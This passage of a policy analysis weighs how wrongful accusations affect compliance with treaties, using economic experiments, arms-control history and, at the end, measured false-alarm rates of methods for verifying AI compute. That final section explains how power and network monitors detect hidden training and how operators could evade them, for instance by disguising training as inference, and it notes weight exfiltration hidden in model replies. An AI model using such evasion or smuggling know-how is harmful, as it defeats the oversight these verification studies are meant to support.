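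The gap was larger in a second study, in which 144 new students each made a single decision. Under wrongful fines, 91.7% of students stole, compared with 75.0% under missed violations. Each group had 36 students, so the difference was six people.

Stealing was worth €5 on average in both cases, but at different levels of wealth. Under wrongful fines, a thief was sure to finish with €10, while an honest student finished with €10 or nothing. Under missed violations, an honest student was sure to finish with €10, while a thief finished with €10 or €20. Risk aversion alone could explain the gap. The experimenters changed the starting money in two further groups to separate risk aversion from any dislike of wrongful punishment.

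| Share of students who stole | €0 or €10 at stake | €10 or €20 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a wrongful fine | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| 50% chance of a missed violation | 94.4% | 75.0% |

The large differences in the table are between the two levels of wealth. When the students had the same amounts at stake, the kind of error made no significant difference.

The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Neither found a separate aversion to wrongful punishment that changed what people did. In Copenhagen, the exception to symmetry appeared when the error rate was 50% and the fine would otherwise have deterred, the treatment closest to the Milan game. Design may explain some of the remaining difference between the experiments. Each Copenhagen student made both decisions, as did each student in the first Milan study, where the gap between the two errors was only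 about five percentage points. That gap grew to 17 points when different students faced each error. People who see both versions may notice that the average payoffs are the same.

The Copenhagen students thought wrongful fines were less fair than missed violations. The experimenters paid them to predict the most common opinion in their session, and 58% predicted "unfair" or "very unfair" for a wrongful fine, compared with 45% for a missed violation. But their contributions did not reflect this opinion, and students who had just experienced a wrongful fine did not contribute significantly less in the next phase.

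### When the other players punish

A computer imposed the fines in Copenhagen and Milan. Under a treaty without a strong inspectorate, states would have to punish each other, as the two governments do in Gan's model when one of them resumes the race. Players also punish each other in some public goods games, where they can see what the others contributed and pay to reduce another player's earnings.

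Even a modest error rate can reduce players' earnings in such a game. *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017) describes a 2012 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner in which a contributor had a 10% chance of being reported to the other players as a free rider, someone who gives nothing. Earnings fell sharply. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner let the majority decide whom to punish. Groups earned more than when members punished individually, but false reports still reduced their earnings.

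Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni varied the error rate in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). Their 192 participants in Bonn, mostly students, played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each saw a report of every other member's contribution, which was always right, right 90% of the time or right 50% of the time. A wrong report showed a random number. A player could pay one unit to take three from another.

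Players punished more when reports were less reliable, although the researchers had expected doubt to make them hold back. They punished on 13% of occasions when reports were always right, 18% when one in ten was wrong and 25% when half were wrong. Each punishment was slightly milder, but total punishment still rose. Much of the increase seems to have come from false reports that made many contributors look like free riders. Players punished very low reported contributions less severely when reports were unreliable.

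| Reports | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of the possible gain from cooperation achieved in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, punishment allowed | 16.8 | 69% |
| 10% wrong, punishment allowed | 16.4 | 44% |
| 50% wrong, punishment allowed | 11.3 | 8% |
| 50% wrong, no punishment | 8.8 | 34% |

With 10% errors, people cooperated almost as much as before but lost part of the benefit to punishment. The fall from 69% to 44% is only weakly significant, because each row covers just 12 groups. With 50% errors, the players would have earned more without the power to punish, even though using it was optional.

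Grechenig and colleagues also tracked how players responded to punishment. For each punishment point received, players who had contributed less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while those who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5. The cut was about as large when reports were unreliable, so these contributors did not appear to excuse the punishment as an honest mistake. However, the experimenters did not assign punishment at random, so the punished contributors may have differed from the rest in other ways.

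Players in Copenhagen may not have reacted in a comparable way because a computer made the errors. A contributor can see a fine from another player as an insult, but is unlikely to take a machine's random error personally. If that is the reason, a wrongful sanction from a rival state would damage cooperation more than the same sanction from a neutral inspectorate. None of the experiments covered here compared fines from players with errors by a computer, and the Copenhagen game was also much shorter, which could explain the difference instead.

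The researchers apply their result to treaties. They observe that states often have poor information about each other's conduct, and that many agreements require members to disclose information and carry light sanctions or none. They see this as a sensible response to the danger of wrongful punishment. This explanation fits their findings, but states have other reasons to avoid heavy sanctions, such as wanting to protect their own freedom of action.

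### Voting for a sanction scheme

Participants in these experiments could not choose the sanctions they faced. In Hangzhou, Markussen and colleagues let groups of five vote between punishment by other members and automatic fines from a central authority, which is closer to deciding whether to join an agreement. Of the 475 participants, 235 played the main version, in which each member either contributed 20 points or kept them. The central authority charged every member 3 points a round and fined each reported free rider 16 points. After trying both schemes, groups voted four times by majority rule.

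In some groups, one or both schemes relied on reports that were wrong 10% of the time. These reports could misidentify contributors as free riders or free riders as contributors.

| Which scheme had false reports | Groups choosing central fines | Average earnings, member punishment | Average earnings, central fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 50% | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Member punishment only | over 90% | 25.3 | 35.7 |
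| Central fines only | about 30% | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Both | about 70% | 27.9 | 30.5 |

Support fell for whichever scheme made mistakes, and it fell further when the mistakes affected punishment by members. When both schemes made errors, support for central fines rose. Only 47 groups took part in this version, and of the three changes from the error-free vote, only the jump to over 90% is statistically significant overall. A parallel version in which players could contribute any amount gave broadly similar results.

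Earnings explain about half of the effect on votes. The authors suggest that the rest reflects reluctance to punish someone who may be innocent, and a feeling of betrayal when another member punishes an honest contributor. They did not measure either feeling directly. Members punished less accurately when reports could be false. They punished 22% of contributors, up from 12%, and 72% of free riders, down from 78%.

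The central fine also shows how errors affect cooperation when the penalty is within the workable range. A free rider paid the 16-point fine with a probability of 90% and a contributor with a probability of 10%, so contributing saved 12.8 points in expected fines. It cost 12 points, because a contributor gave up 20 and got 8 back. Contributing therefore still earned 0.8 points more than free riding, and selfish players who understood this would all have contributed. When groups first tried the central fines, contributions averaged about 19 of the 20 points without errors and about 17 with them. Among groups that chose central fines in later rounds, contributions recovered to 18.9 where only that scheme had errors, but averaged 17.1 where both schemes did. Some players seem to have needed time to work out that contributing still earned them more. But the groups that chose the scheme were probably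 those that coped best with it, so learning may explain only part of the recovery.

When only the central fines had errors, groups earned 30.1 points in their first phase with those fines and 27.5 in their first phase of accurate punishment by members. Yet 60% chose punishment by members in the first vote. They may have rejected the fines because the scheme was certain to punish some innocent people, or because they expected members to get better at punishing, as members later did.

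The ballot had no option for going without sanctions, so it cannot show how many people would stay out of an agreement. Earnings suggest that some would have been tempted to do so. Where both schemes had errors, groups earned 33.3 points a round in the opening phase without sanctions, more than they later earned under either scheme. But contributions were falling quickly in that phase, so sanctions might have looked better after a longer period without them.

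### Audited taxpayers

Tax authorities deal with many honest people and sometimes wrongly suspect them. Grechenig and colleagues cite Feld and Frey, who argue that people pay taxes partly out of a sense of mutual obligation, and that officials can weaken it by treating taxpayers disrespectfully. On this view, a tax authority should give taxpayers the benefit of the doubt.

An audit that clears a taxpayer takes time and causes worry, but it ends without a penalty, so it is not a wrongful sanction. If cleared taxpayers then paid less tax, resentment might be the reason, but they might also have learned what auditors fail to check or concluded that another audit was unlikely for some years. Inspectors would have the same difficulty interpreting an AI developer's conduct after an inspection that found nothing.

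### From students to AI developers

The participants were mostly students who earned between about $9 and $20 for an hour or so of play. A company with lawyers and analysts would probably follow the fine model more closely. The Copenhagen data give some support for this. With the heavier fine and 50% errors, students who did well on a test of careful reasoning offered an average of 6.7 points to avoid wrongful fines, compared with 5.5 for students overall and a predicted 8. Arithmetic mistakes, which may have reduced contributions in Hangzhou, should also matter less to a firm that can model its options.

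The size of these effects does not carry over to AI safety agreements. The Copenhagen and Milan experiments used error rates of 25% and 50%, and at either rate their fines made honesty a losing choice, so their results come from outside the workable penalty range. An agreement with a p_h of a few percent and a penalty well above the floor might lose very little compliance. The Hangzhou fines come closest to that situation, but they were barely above the floor.

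The Milan students also reacted strongly to the possibility of leaving with nothing. A developer would probably react the same way only if a single sanction could ruin it.

All of these games lack several features of real agreements. The wrongly punished students could not appeal, explain themselves or leave. In Bonn and Hangzhou the researchers also concealed players' identities from one round to the next, so nobody could retaliate against a particular accuser or build a reputation for honesty. States and large developers know who accused them. Knowing this could make a wrongful finding easier to correct, or it could start a feud. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely.

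Punishments in the Milan game were also private. Rizzolli and Stanca suggest that public shame can strengthen deterrence when only guilty people suffer it, because people can avoid it by being honest. If innocent people may be shamed too, honesty no longer protects them. AI regulators are likely to publish their findings, so experiments with private fines may understate the harm of a wrongful finding.

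Another difference works in the opposite direction. The students knew the exact error rates, whereas developers would have to infer them from past cases. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Isaac Ehrlich's argument that a wrongful conviction can strengthen deterrence if others believe it was deserved. A developer that sees a rival punished may conclude that inspectors are good at catching cheats, although the rival, knowing it was innocent, will conclude the opposite.

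## Has fear of wrongful accusation kept states or companies out of agreements?

Unlike the students in those experiments, who had to play, governments and companies can refuse to join an agreement, and they usually say why. Their public reasons are not fully reliable, because a government that dislikes a treaty on other grounds may complain about unfair accusers instead.

### The biological weapons protocol

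The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no way to check compliance. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol to provide one. States would declare facilities capable of both peaceful and military work, inspectors would visit some of them routinely, and a state that suspected a violation could request an investigation. By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed a compromise text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States would not support the text, even with changes.

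One of his reasons was a fear of wrongful accusation. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues that a company would have to use the protocol's confidentiality rules to hide its trade secrets from inspectors, and that doing so could attract suspicion. Countries or competitors that wanted to cause trouble could then make unfounded allegations. Refuting them would be costly, and the company would probably have lost business by then anyway.

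Mahley spent much longer on other objections. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would therefore declare an almost random sample of their facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He also worried about the risk to trade secrets and to research on defences against germ weapons, and he rejected other delegations' demands to dissolve existing export controls.

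Mahley said the United States could not accept the risk of false allegations when it saw no corresponding benefit in stopping weapons programmes. In the fine model, the lack of benefit means V is close to zero, so even a small risk of wrongful sanctions will keep a state out, as will the ordinary cost of compliance. Mahley thought no modification could make the protocol achieve its aims, so better protection against false charges would probably not have changed his answer. Pearson and colleagues reject some of his premises, arguing that several American concerns had no basis in the draft text.

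The American drug industry put more emphasis on error. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett, 1998) sets out the position of PhRMA, an association whose members develop most of the world's new medicines. PhRMA insisted on due process and the presumption of innocence, and worried mainly about losing secrets, undeserved damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation.

*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2016), a joint paper by PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists that first appeared in August 2000, reports that the industry supported annual declarations and challenge investigations but opposed routine visits. A challenge investigation starts with an accusation, but it required evidence and a vote by a council of member states, so an honest company would seldom face one. Routine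 visits involved no accusation, but they would go mostly to honest companies, and PhRMA thought each one put secrets and reputations at risk. Industry groups also doubted that these visits would catch anybody. Lisa Seachrist reported their view that a weapons maker with plenty of warning could flush its equipment with bleach.

The wish to protect company secrets explains the industry's position at least as well as fear of wrongful accusation does. According to a sidebar to the joint paper, the loss of a single bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars. Most of the safeguards PhRMA requested also concerned secrets. It wanted site managers to decide what inspectors could see, and companies to have a say in choosing the inspectors. One request, to let companies help write and approve the declarations about their own plants, would also have reduced errors.

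### The International Criminal Court

Fear of bad-faith accusation was more prominent in the American refusal to join the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. President Clinton signed the court's founding treaty on 31 December 2000 but warned that it had serious flaws. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join. Marc Grossman, an under secretary of state, said the prosecutor had too few outside checks, which left the court open to politically motivated prosecutions. He also objected that the court weakened the UN Security Council and claimed authority over citizens of countries that had never joined.

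The treaty does require judges to approve any investigation that the prosecutor opens on his or her own initiative, and it lets the court take a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. These protections did not satisfy the administration. However, a government may object to foreign judges trying its soldiers whether or not the soldiers are guilty, and Grossman did not distinguish between innocent and guilty soldiers in the reasons he gave.

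Staying out also gives limited protection, because the court can try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. In 2020 its appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American personnel. Membership would have added the risk of prosecution for acts at home and in other non-member countries. Since Americans faced the first risk either way, only the added risk could have kept the United States out, together with its objection to the court's authority as such.

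### The EU's code for AI models

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Google signed the whole code but warned that requirements to reveal trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe.

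Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty comes closest to a fear of error, because an unclear rule can lead to a wrongful finding, as the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework showed. But he did not claim that regulators would punish compliant companies, and his other complaint was about the content of the rules. xAI's choice is also hard to explain by fear of error. Under the safety chapter, developers judge which risks are acceptable, which leaves more room for dispute than a list of documents to provide. A company mainly worried about wrongful findings would more likely have refused that chapter. Refusing the code also did not release either company from the Act.

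### The test ban and the opposite error

The US Senate had worried about the opposite error, that violations would go undetected. On 13 October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and 67 needed for ratification. Opponents argued that the United States might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable, and that other countries could test in secret. A former Senate staffer recalls in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* that "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, was a major concern during the debates. He was defending more recent American claims of secret testing, so he had a reason to stress the point, but hardly anyone disputes that verification was central to the debate.

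In the fine model, p_c does not affect the decision to join. The vote qualifies that result. It holds for a party's own chance of being caught, but if other members can cheat undetected, honest parties may stay out because they doubt they would get anything in return.

China worried about false accusation in the nuclear test ban negotiations. Late in the talks, it held out over possible abuse of on-site inspections, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. It had opposed treating a state's own intelligence, such as satellite data, the same as data from the treaty's shared monitoring network, according to CAPSS (2026). The treaty lets states use either to request an inspection. China still signed in 1996, but neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

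### The search of the Yinhe

China had recent experience of American intelligence. In July 1993 the United States received reports that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, who then led the State Department's intelligence analysis of China, said in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that his colleagues considered the evidence "solid gold". He said they did not want to raise the matter while the ship was still in a Chinese port because they feared that China would remove the chemicals.

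China denied the charge and made the dispute public in early August. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf. Accounts differ about why the ship could not dock. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, said that Washington forced Middle Eastern governments to turn it away, which kept it at sea for 24 days. The Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that American diplomats spent days looking for a Gulf state that would let it dock for an inspection.

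China first refused a search, arguing that its word should be enough, but then agreed to one at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led the search, with a Chinese delegation and American experts present. According to Tkacik, the inspectors went straight to the suspect container and found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods. They then searched the rest of the ship's 600 or so containers and found none of the chemicals.

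In September the State Department admitted that the search had found nothing. Its spokesman called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate" but defended acting on credible evidence. According to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*, China demanded a public apology and $13 million in compensation, and the United States declined both. The global ban on chemical weapons had not yet entered into force, so China could not appeal to the body that now administers it.

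Nobody has publicly established how the mistake happened. Some American officials continued to believe that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. In Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*, Hua gave a different explanation from his sources in China. They told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list, that Chinese customs stopped the export after intercepting an American agent's report, and that Washington then acted on out-of-date information. If so, the intelligence was right about the planned export but wrong about the ship. Tkacik could not tell whether China had set a trap or the United States had been unlucky. Hua denied that it was a trap, but his account was second-hand.

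China immediately used the error to dispute another American accusation. The United States had recently imposed trade sanctions on China for allegedly sending missile parts to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times article *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that officials in Beijing argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the Yinhe, it could be wrong about the missile parts too. In 2001 Tkacik said that China had cited the Yinhe ever since as a reason to dismiss American claims.

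The error may also have made the accuser more cautious. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, predicted this within days. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*, a later report on other shipments, suggested that the United States might be reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence. If the United States did become more cautious, the false accusation reduced the chance of punishing real violations afterwards, and p_c fell.

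The evidence that the Yinhe influenced China's treaty decisions is thinner. Tkacik believed that the first American inquiry went to Sha Zukang, who later criticised the test ban's inspection rules as China's disarmament ambassador. This suggests a connection, but CISAC's summary of China's part in those negotiations does not mention the ship. The episode also did not keep China out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. China had signed that treaty in January 1993, months before the search, and ratified it in 1997.

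### Secrets as a rival explanation

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a different reason for refusals. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as the layout of a base or how few shells it holds, which a rival can use in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes easy to attack. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal.

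The minimum comes from the monitored state's temptation to cheat. In each period, a secret programme costs k and produces a weapon with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. Let S be the surplus that the agreement creates, which the monitored state can lose by cheating, and W the advantage of having the weapon over being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, the state complies if

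[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λW − k

The left-hand side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either by the monitors or because the new weapon becomes apparent. The right-hand side is the expected gain from trying. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 2 for S, 10 for W and 0.2 for k, monitors must detect at least a third of unfinished programmes.

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitors never raise a false alarm. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their results, and that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. In a rough extension of the example, an honest state has a 10% chance in each period of losing the surplus through a false alarm. The left-hand side then falls by 0.1·S, and the required detection rate rises from 33% to 44%. Error or secrecy alone can prevent an agreement, but they can also do so in combination.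 A state that could safely tolerate monitoring only up to a 40% detection rate would accept the agreement without false alarms but refuse it with them.

There is strong historical evidence that states have resisted inspection to protect secrets, partly because the record includes private communications between officials. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces. The Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which Britain could accept only as long as other countries did not know. The same governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone entering a shipyard.

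The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is closer to a test, because the proposed inspections changed during the negotiations. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that the United States could not accept them either. In the second round, negotiators limited the most sensitive monitoring to one production plant and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides then agreed. The new procedure was not the only reason, since the Soviet leadership had also come to believe that its military exaggerated the danger of inspections.

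Iraq shows how secrecy can cause a wrongful accusation. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office in charge of both concealing weapons and guarding him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared a coup or assassination, and he had some reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Iraq was not acting in good faith, since it planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. But it had suspended them by 1996, so the belief that they were active in 2003 was false, and that belief contributed to a war. Mahley argued that drug companies faced a smaller version of this problem, because protecting their secrets could make them look guilty.

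### Why states accepted chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and intrusive inspections. Members declare relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors to them, and any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The United States joined, although it later rejected similar arrangements for biological weapons.

Mahley explained part of the difference when he rejected the biological protocol. The chemicals used to make poison gas are toxic and corrosive, and producing them is economical only in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. States could declare all of these plants, and inspectors could visit each one repeatedly. An undeclared plant would itself be suspicious. Violations therefore looked different from ordinary business, which made cheating easier to find and false alarms less likely. By contrast,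 almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be put to military use.

The convention also protects secrets. Under its managed access rules, the inspected state negotiates what inspectors see and may hide sensitive material, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in another way. The American chemical industry helped write these rules, according to Klotz and colleagues. In September 2000, Susan Koch of the US Defense Department told Congress that the department's sites had received some 270 inspections and monitoring visits since 1997 and that, to the department's knowledge, none had exposed sensitive information (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Direct support for the inspections had cost about $26 million in just over two years. These were military sites, however, and a drug company might have more to lose if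 an inspector saw its production line.

Koch also said the American negotiating position on biology would protect secrets at least as well and cost less. Ten months later, under a new president, Mahley judged the safeguards in the compromise text insufficient. He was assessing a different document, but the contrast suggests that assessments of the risk to secrets were partly political. CSIS (2004) later worked with industry scientists on trial inspections to test whether monitoring could protect trade secrets.

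Members of the chemical convention also restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a commercial reason to support ratification. In the fine model, these restrictions raise V, so a party can tolerate a higher risk of error. Members had faced few formal accusations, and Koch reported that no state had yet used a challenge inspection. The United States accepted intrusive inspections, but the law Congress passed to implement the convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

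### Telling the two fears apart

The case of chemical weapons is consistent with both fear of error and fear of exposure. Factories that are easy to recognise need less intrusive inspection and produce fewer false alarms. Where forbidden work resembles ordinary work, as in biology, inspectors have to be more intrusive and are also more likely to be wrong. It is therefore impossible to tell from most past agreements and refusals which of the two fears influenced the decision.

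Better evidence would come from negotiations that changed only the risk of exposing secrets or only the risk of a false accusation. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state has complied. If a state that had refused ordinary inspectors accepted this monitor, while the chance of a false report stayed the same, secrecy would be the more likely reason for its earlier refusal. If it refused the monitor too, but joined once the agreement required stronger proof before any sanction, the more likely reason would be fear of error.

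Accusations based on satellites or spies also help separate the fear of false accusation from the fear of exposing secrets, because nobody has to enter the accused country to make them. China's complaint about the use of foreign intelligence in the nuclear test ban looks like a fear of false accusation, although an inspection that followed an accusation could still expose secrets. China's resistance to the search of the cargo ship Yinhe fits neither fear well. The ship's cargo of toys and pens held few secrets, and an inspection was the quickest way to clear China's name. China objected instead that the ship was sovereign and that the United States was acting as the world's policeman.

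Private records would be the strongest evidence of a state's motives. In the British cabinet papers, officials worried about exposure when they had no audience to persuade. For the American refusals of 2001 and 2002, the evidence that officials feared false accusation comes mainly from speeches defending a decision already made.

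## How often would verification accuse an honest AI developer?

No AI treaty has yet put inspectors into data centres, so p_h cannot be estimated from past inspections. The evidence comes from laboratory tests of the proposed methods and from comparing lawful activities with the forbidden ones they resemble. The tests measure only alarms, which may not lead to sanctions.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. With network taps and sensors, verifiers have to infer from outside what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues expect this to leave significant error bars, so they think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

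Suppose inspectors compare the electricity a data centre used with the amount its declared work should have needed, and the comparison has a standard error of 2% of the total. If they raise an alarm whenever more than 3% of the electricity is unexplained, an honest operator sets it off in about 7% of checks. Raising the tolerance to 6% cuts false alarms to roughly one in 700 checks, but an operator that secretly uses 6% of the electricity for a forbidden run then escapes detection half the time.

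### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check is to count the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres to do this and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. An honest operator could fail the count because some chips have broken, been sent back for repair or never been unpacked. With new chips, servers around the world could instead check each chip's location remotely by sending it messages and timing the replies. A congested network delays the replies and makes the chip look farther away than it is.

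Ownership records for AI chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A gap in the records is therefore weak evidence of a violation, at least until an agreement forces owners to declare their chips.

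Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 leading chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that searchers would miss these small sites, but a search for them would also pick out cold stores, factories and conventional data centres. A visit would usually clear the owner of such a building, because it would find no AI chips. A company that lawfully runs AI chips at an undeclared site, one too small to require declaration, would find it harder to prove its innocence.

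### Classifying workloads by their power use

During training, a chip repeatedly processes a batch of data and then updates the model. Inference has no update step, and the difference is visible in the electric current. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models new to it.

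Accuracy reflects both false alarms and missed training, so it doesn't give the false alarm rate by itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari detected training with about 98% accuracy using the chips' own sensors. Their data covered 93 training workloads and 59 others. With every workload counted equally, the software would misclassify about 5% of the lawful work if all its errors were false alarms, and none if they were all missed training.

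Making a classifier harder to fool can also make it more likely to flag honest developers. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a second version of their software on 680 extra recordings in which they had disguised training as inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, then ran both versions on his own recordings from an H200. The second version caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classified every recording of prefill as training. Prefill is the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. It is a routine part of any chatbot service, but it uses the chip's processing power more intensively than writing the reply does. The original version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed one of the three runs with hidden training. Kimpson used different measuring equipment from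 Gargiulo and Kulp and tested a single small model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Kimpson tested a different approach that needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the declared work on the operator's own chip, and software flags anything that looks unlike those recordings. The software wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows when the chip was generating replies and 0.1% of those when it was idle. It raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

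The chip was in use for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. Every reply-writing window that the software flagged by mistake was the first five seconds of a job, so inspectors might be able to remove most of the errors by ignoring the start of each job.

The larger danger is an incomplete set of recordings. Kimpson gives the example of an operator that declares reply-writing, prefill and idle time to inspectors who record only reply-writing. The operator has not cheated, but with such a set the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Software fitted to about four minutes of one job flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would quickly recognize a constant alarm as false, but they might not recognize a false alarm that sounded only when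 a customer placed an unusual order.

An alarm from this monitor also means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's software flagged ordinary non-AI computing as readily as training, and its score could not be used to distinguish them. A developer that forgot to declare a weather simulation has broken the rules only if the agreement requires it to declare all computing rather than just training.

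A treaty might not allow inspectors to attach a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider a single power meter for a whole facility. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls. The researchers set their detector to flag 1% of the five-minute periods in which a simulated data centre was running its declared work. A day has 288 of these periods, so an honest operator would be flagged about three times a day. They then combined the evidence from successive periods, using a test designed to keep the chance of any false alarm below 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated honest days, this test raised three false alarms. After a day, it had caught 87% of the training runs that used the best disguise the researchers found.

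Both the honest work and the training in this study were simulated. The researchers built the inference simulation and have not checked it against a real data centre, so the 0.1% figure holds only if real inference resembles it. They list several lawful activities that could produce a rhythm similar to that of training, including servers that do nothing but prefill, bulk testing of a finished model, and any large batch of inference. Larch's three-week job for its customer was a large batch of inference. The researchers also found a slow pulse on a real Nvidia A100 chip, caused by the chip's power management. Inspectors could keep a list of each facility's innocent rhythms and ignore them, but an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

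Network traffic is a separate clue that chips are being used for training, because chips that train together exchange far more data than most inference requires. Some lawful work also produces heavy traffic, such as copying a model to a new data centre or running one too large for a single server. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections physically, so that groups of chips can send out text but not the data that a large distributed training run would need. Such a limit works without classifying anyone's work, but it would slow honest developers with heavy traffic.

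### Recomputing declared work

A verifier can also ask a developer to declare exactly what it computed and then repeat a sample. The rounding differences described earlier can stop an honest result from matching. Training also has no single correct result to compare with, because two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce different and equally valid models, according to *SciCheck* (2026). A verifier can get nearly the same result by repeating a few steps from a recorded starting point, with the same data in the same order. But a developer that trained lawfully and lost some of those records would have no reliable way to pass.

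Some lawful work cannot be repeated. An AI system that searches the web or queries a live database, for example, will get different answers the next day. The verifier can feed the recorded answers back in, as *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes, but this does not prove that those answers were real. The same paper uses the median of several repetitions, because ordinary variation in a single one can lead the verifier to reject an honest record.

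Measured error rates are low for checks on inference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to catch thieves who smuggle a model's weights (the numbers that define it) out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's replies. The verifier repeats the inference with the same random seed and looks for words that the model was unlikely to have produced. On one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to below 0.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Even at that rate, a verifier that ran a million checks a day would get about 100 false positives. The check would also flag software bugs, which an agreement would have no reason to punish.

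The table brings together the measured rates. They are not directly comparable, because the tests counted different things.

| Method | Test conditions | False alarms on lawful work |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip, recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | One real chip, small model | 0.6% of five-second windows of reply-writing, 0.1% of idle windows |
| The same, with recordings of reply-writing only | Same chip | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
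| Original classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp, run by Kimpson | Prefill on one real chip | 2.4% of windows |
| Hardened version of that classifier | Same recordings | 100% of windows |
| Facility power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 2,000 simulated days | 0.15% of days |
| Recomputed inference (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*) | One open model | 0.01% |

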